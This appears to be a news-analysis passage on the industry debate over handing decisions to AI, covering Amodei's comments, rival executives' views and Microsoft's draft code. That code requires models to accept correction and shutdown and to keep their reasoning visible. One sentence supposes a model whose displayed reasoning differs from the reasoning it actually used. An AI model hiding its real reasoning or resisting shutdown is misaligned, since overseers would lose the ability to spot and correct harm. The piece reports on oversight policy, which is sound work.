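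According to Mills, supporters think it would be foolish, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control once AI has proved better than anyone at curing diseases or preventing disasters. They argue, for example, that if statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

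An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, where faster decisions don't justify giving up self-determination.

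Amodei treats governing differently from carrying out tasks. He wrote that handing governance to AI would be "a terrible idea", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. He has mixed views on letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He thinks more autonomy is clearly desirable in many such cases and would save lives, but he would accept limits where AI builds the next AI systems or where people need time to adapt to job losses.

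The distinction between tasks and government is useful, but some decisions involve both. Designing an embankment is a task, but a machine's design can easily determine who loses their home to make room for it, which is a matter of government.

Amodei's rivals put more emphasis on human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called a gradual handover a terrible idea. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman then asked AI companies to agree on limits to how smart AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) quotes Amodei accusing unnamed competitors of repeating slogans about human control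 "without actually doing anything different in their products".

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the whole industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. He says people accept this future because they think it is inevitable, though not all of them think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He urged his audience to reject it.

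Microsoft had already published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September. The draft makes AI subordinate to people, according to Gibson's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026). Models must stay within the goals their operators set, keep their reasoning visible, and accept correction or complete shutdown by authorised people. Any system that a model delegates work to must obey the same limits. Microsoft invited comments for six weeks and plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts. In November he sided with Amodei against the slogans.

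Microsoft's rules would make a veto easier to use, because a model that accepts shutdown won't resist the order. Someone still has to notice the problem before the harm is done, and the model's visible reasoning helps with that only if it is the reasoning the model actually used.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that all the companies oppose a handover to AI without having a stable alternative. He knows of only one plan that avoids a handover and isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI. He also thinks it is unfair to object to giving AI any decisions at all, since anyone who uses a coding agent already gives it some.

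People can also lose control without a formal handover, if they keep voting but come to depend on machines for most of the work and thinking behind the vote. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, wants AI companies to report to government how much of the relevant work they have automated. A council could keep a simpler record of how often it rejects the plan its predictor ranks first, and whether it did so for a reason the prediction didn't account for.
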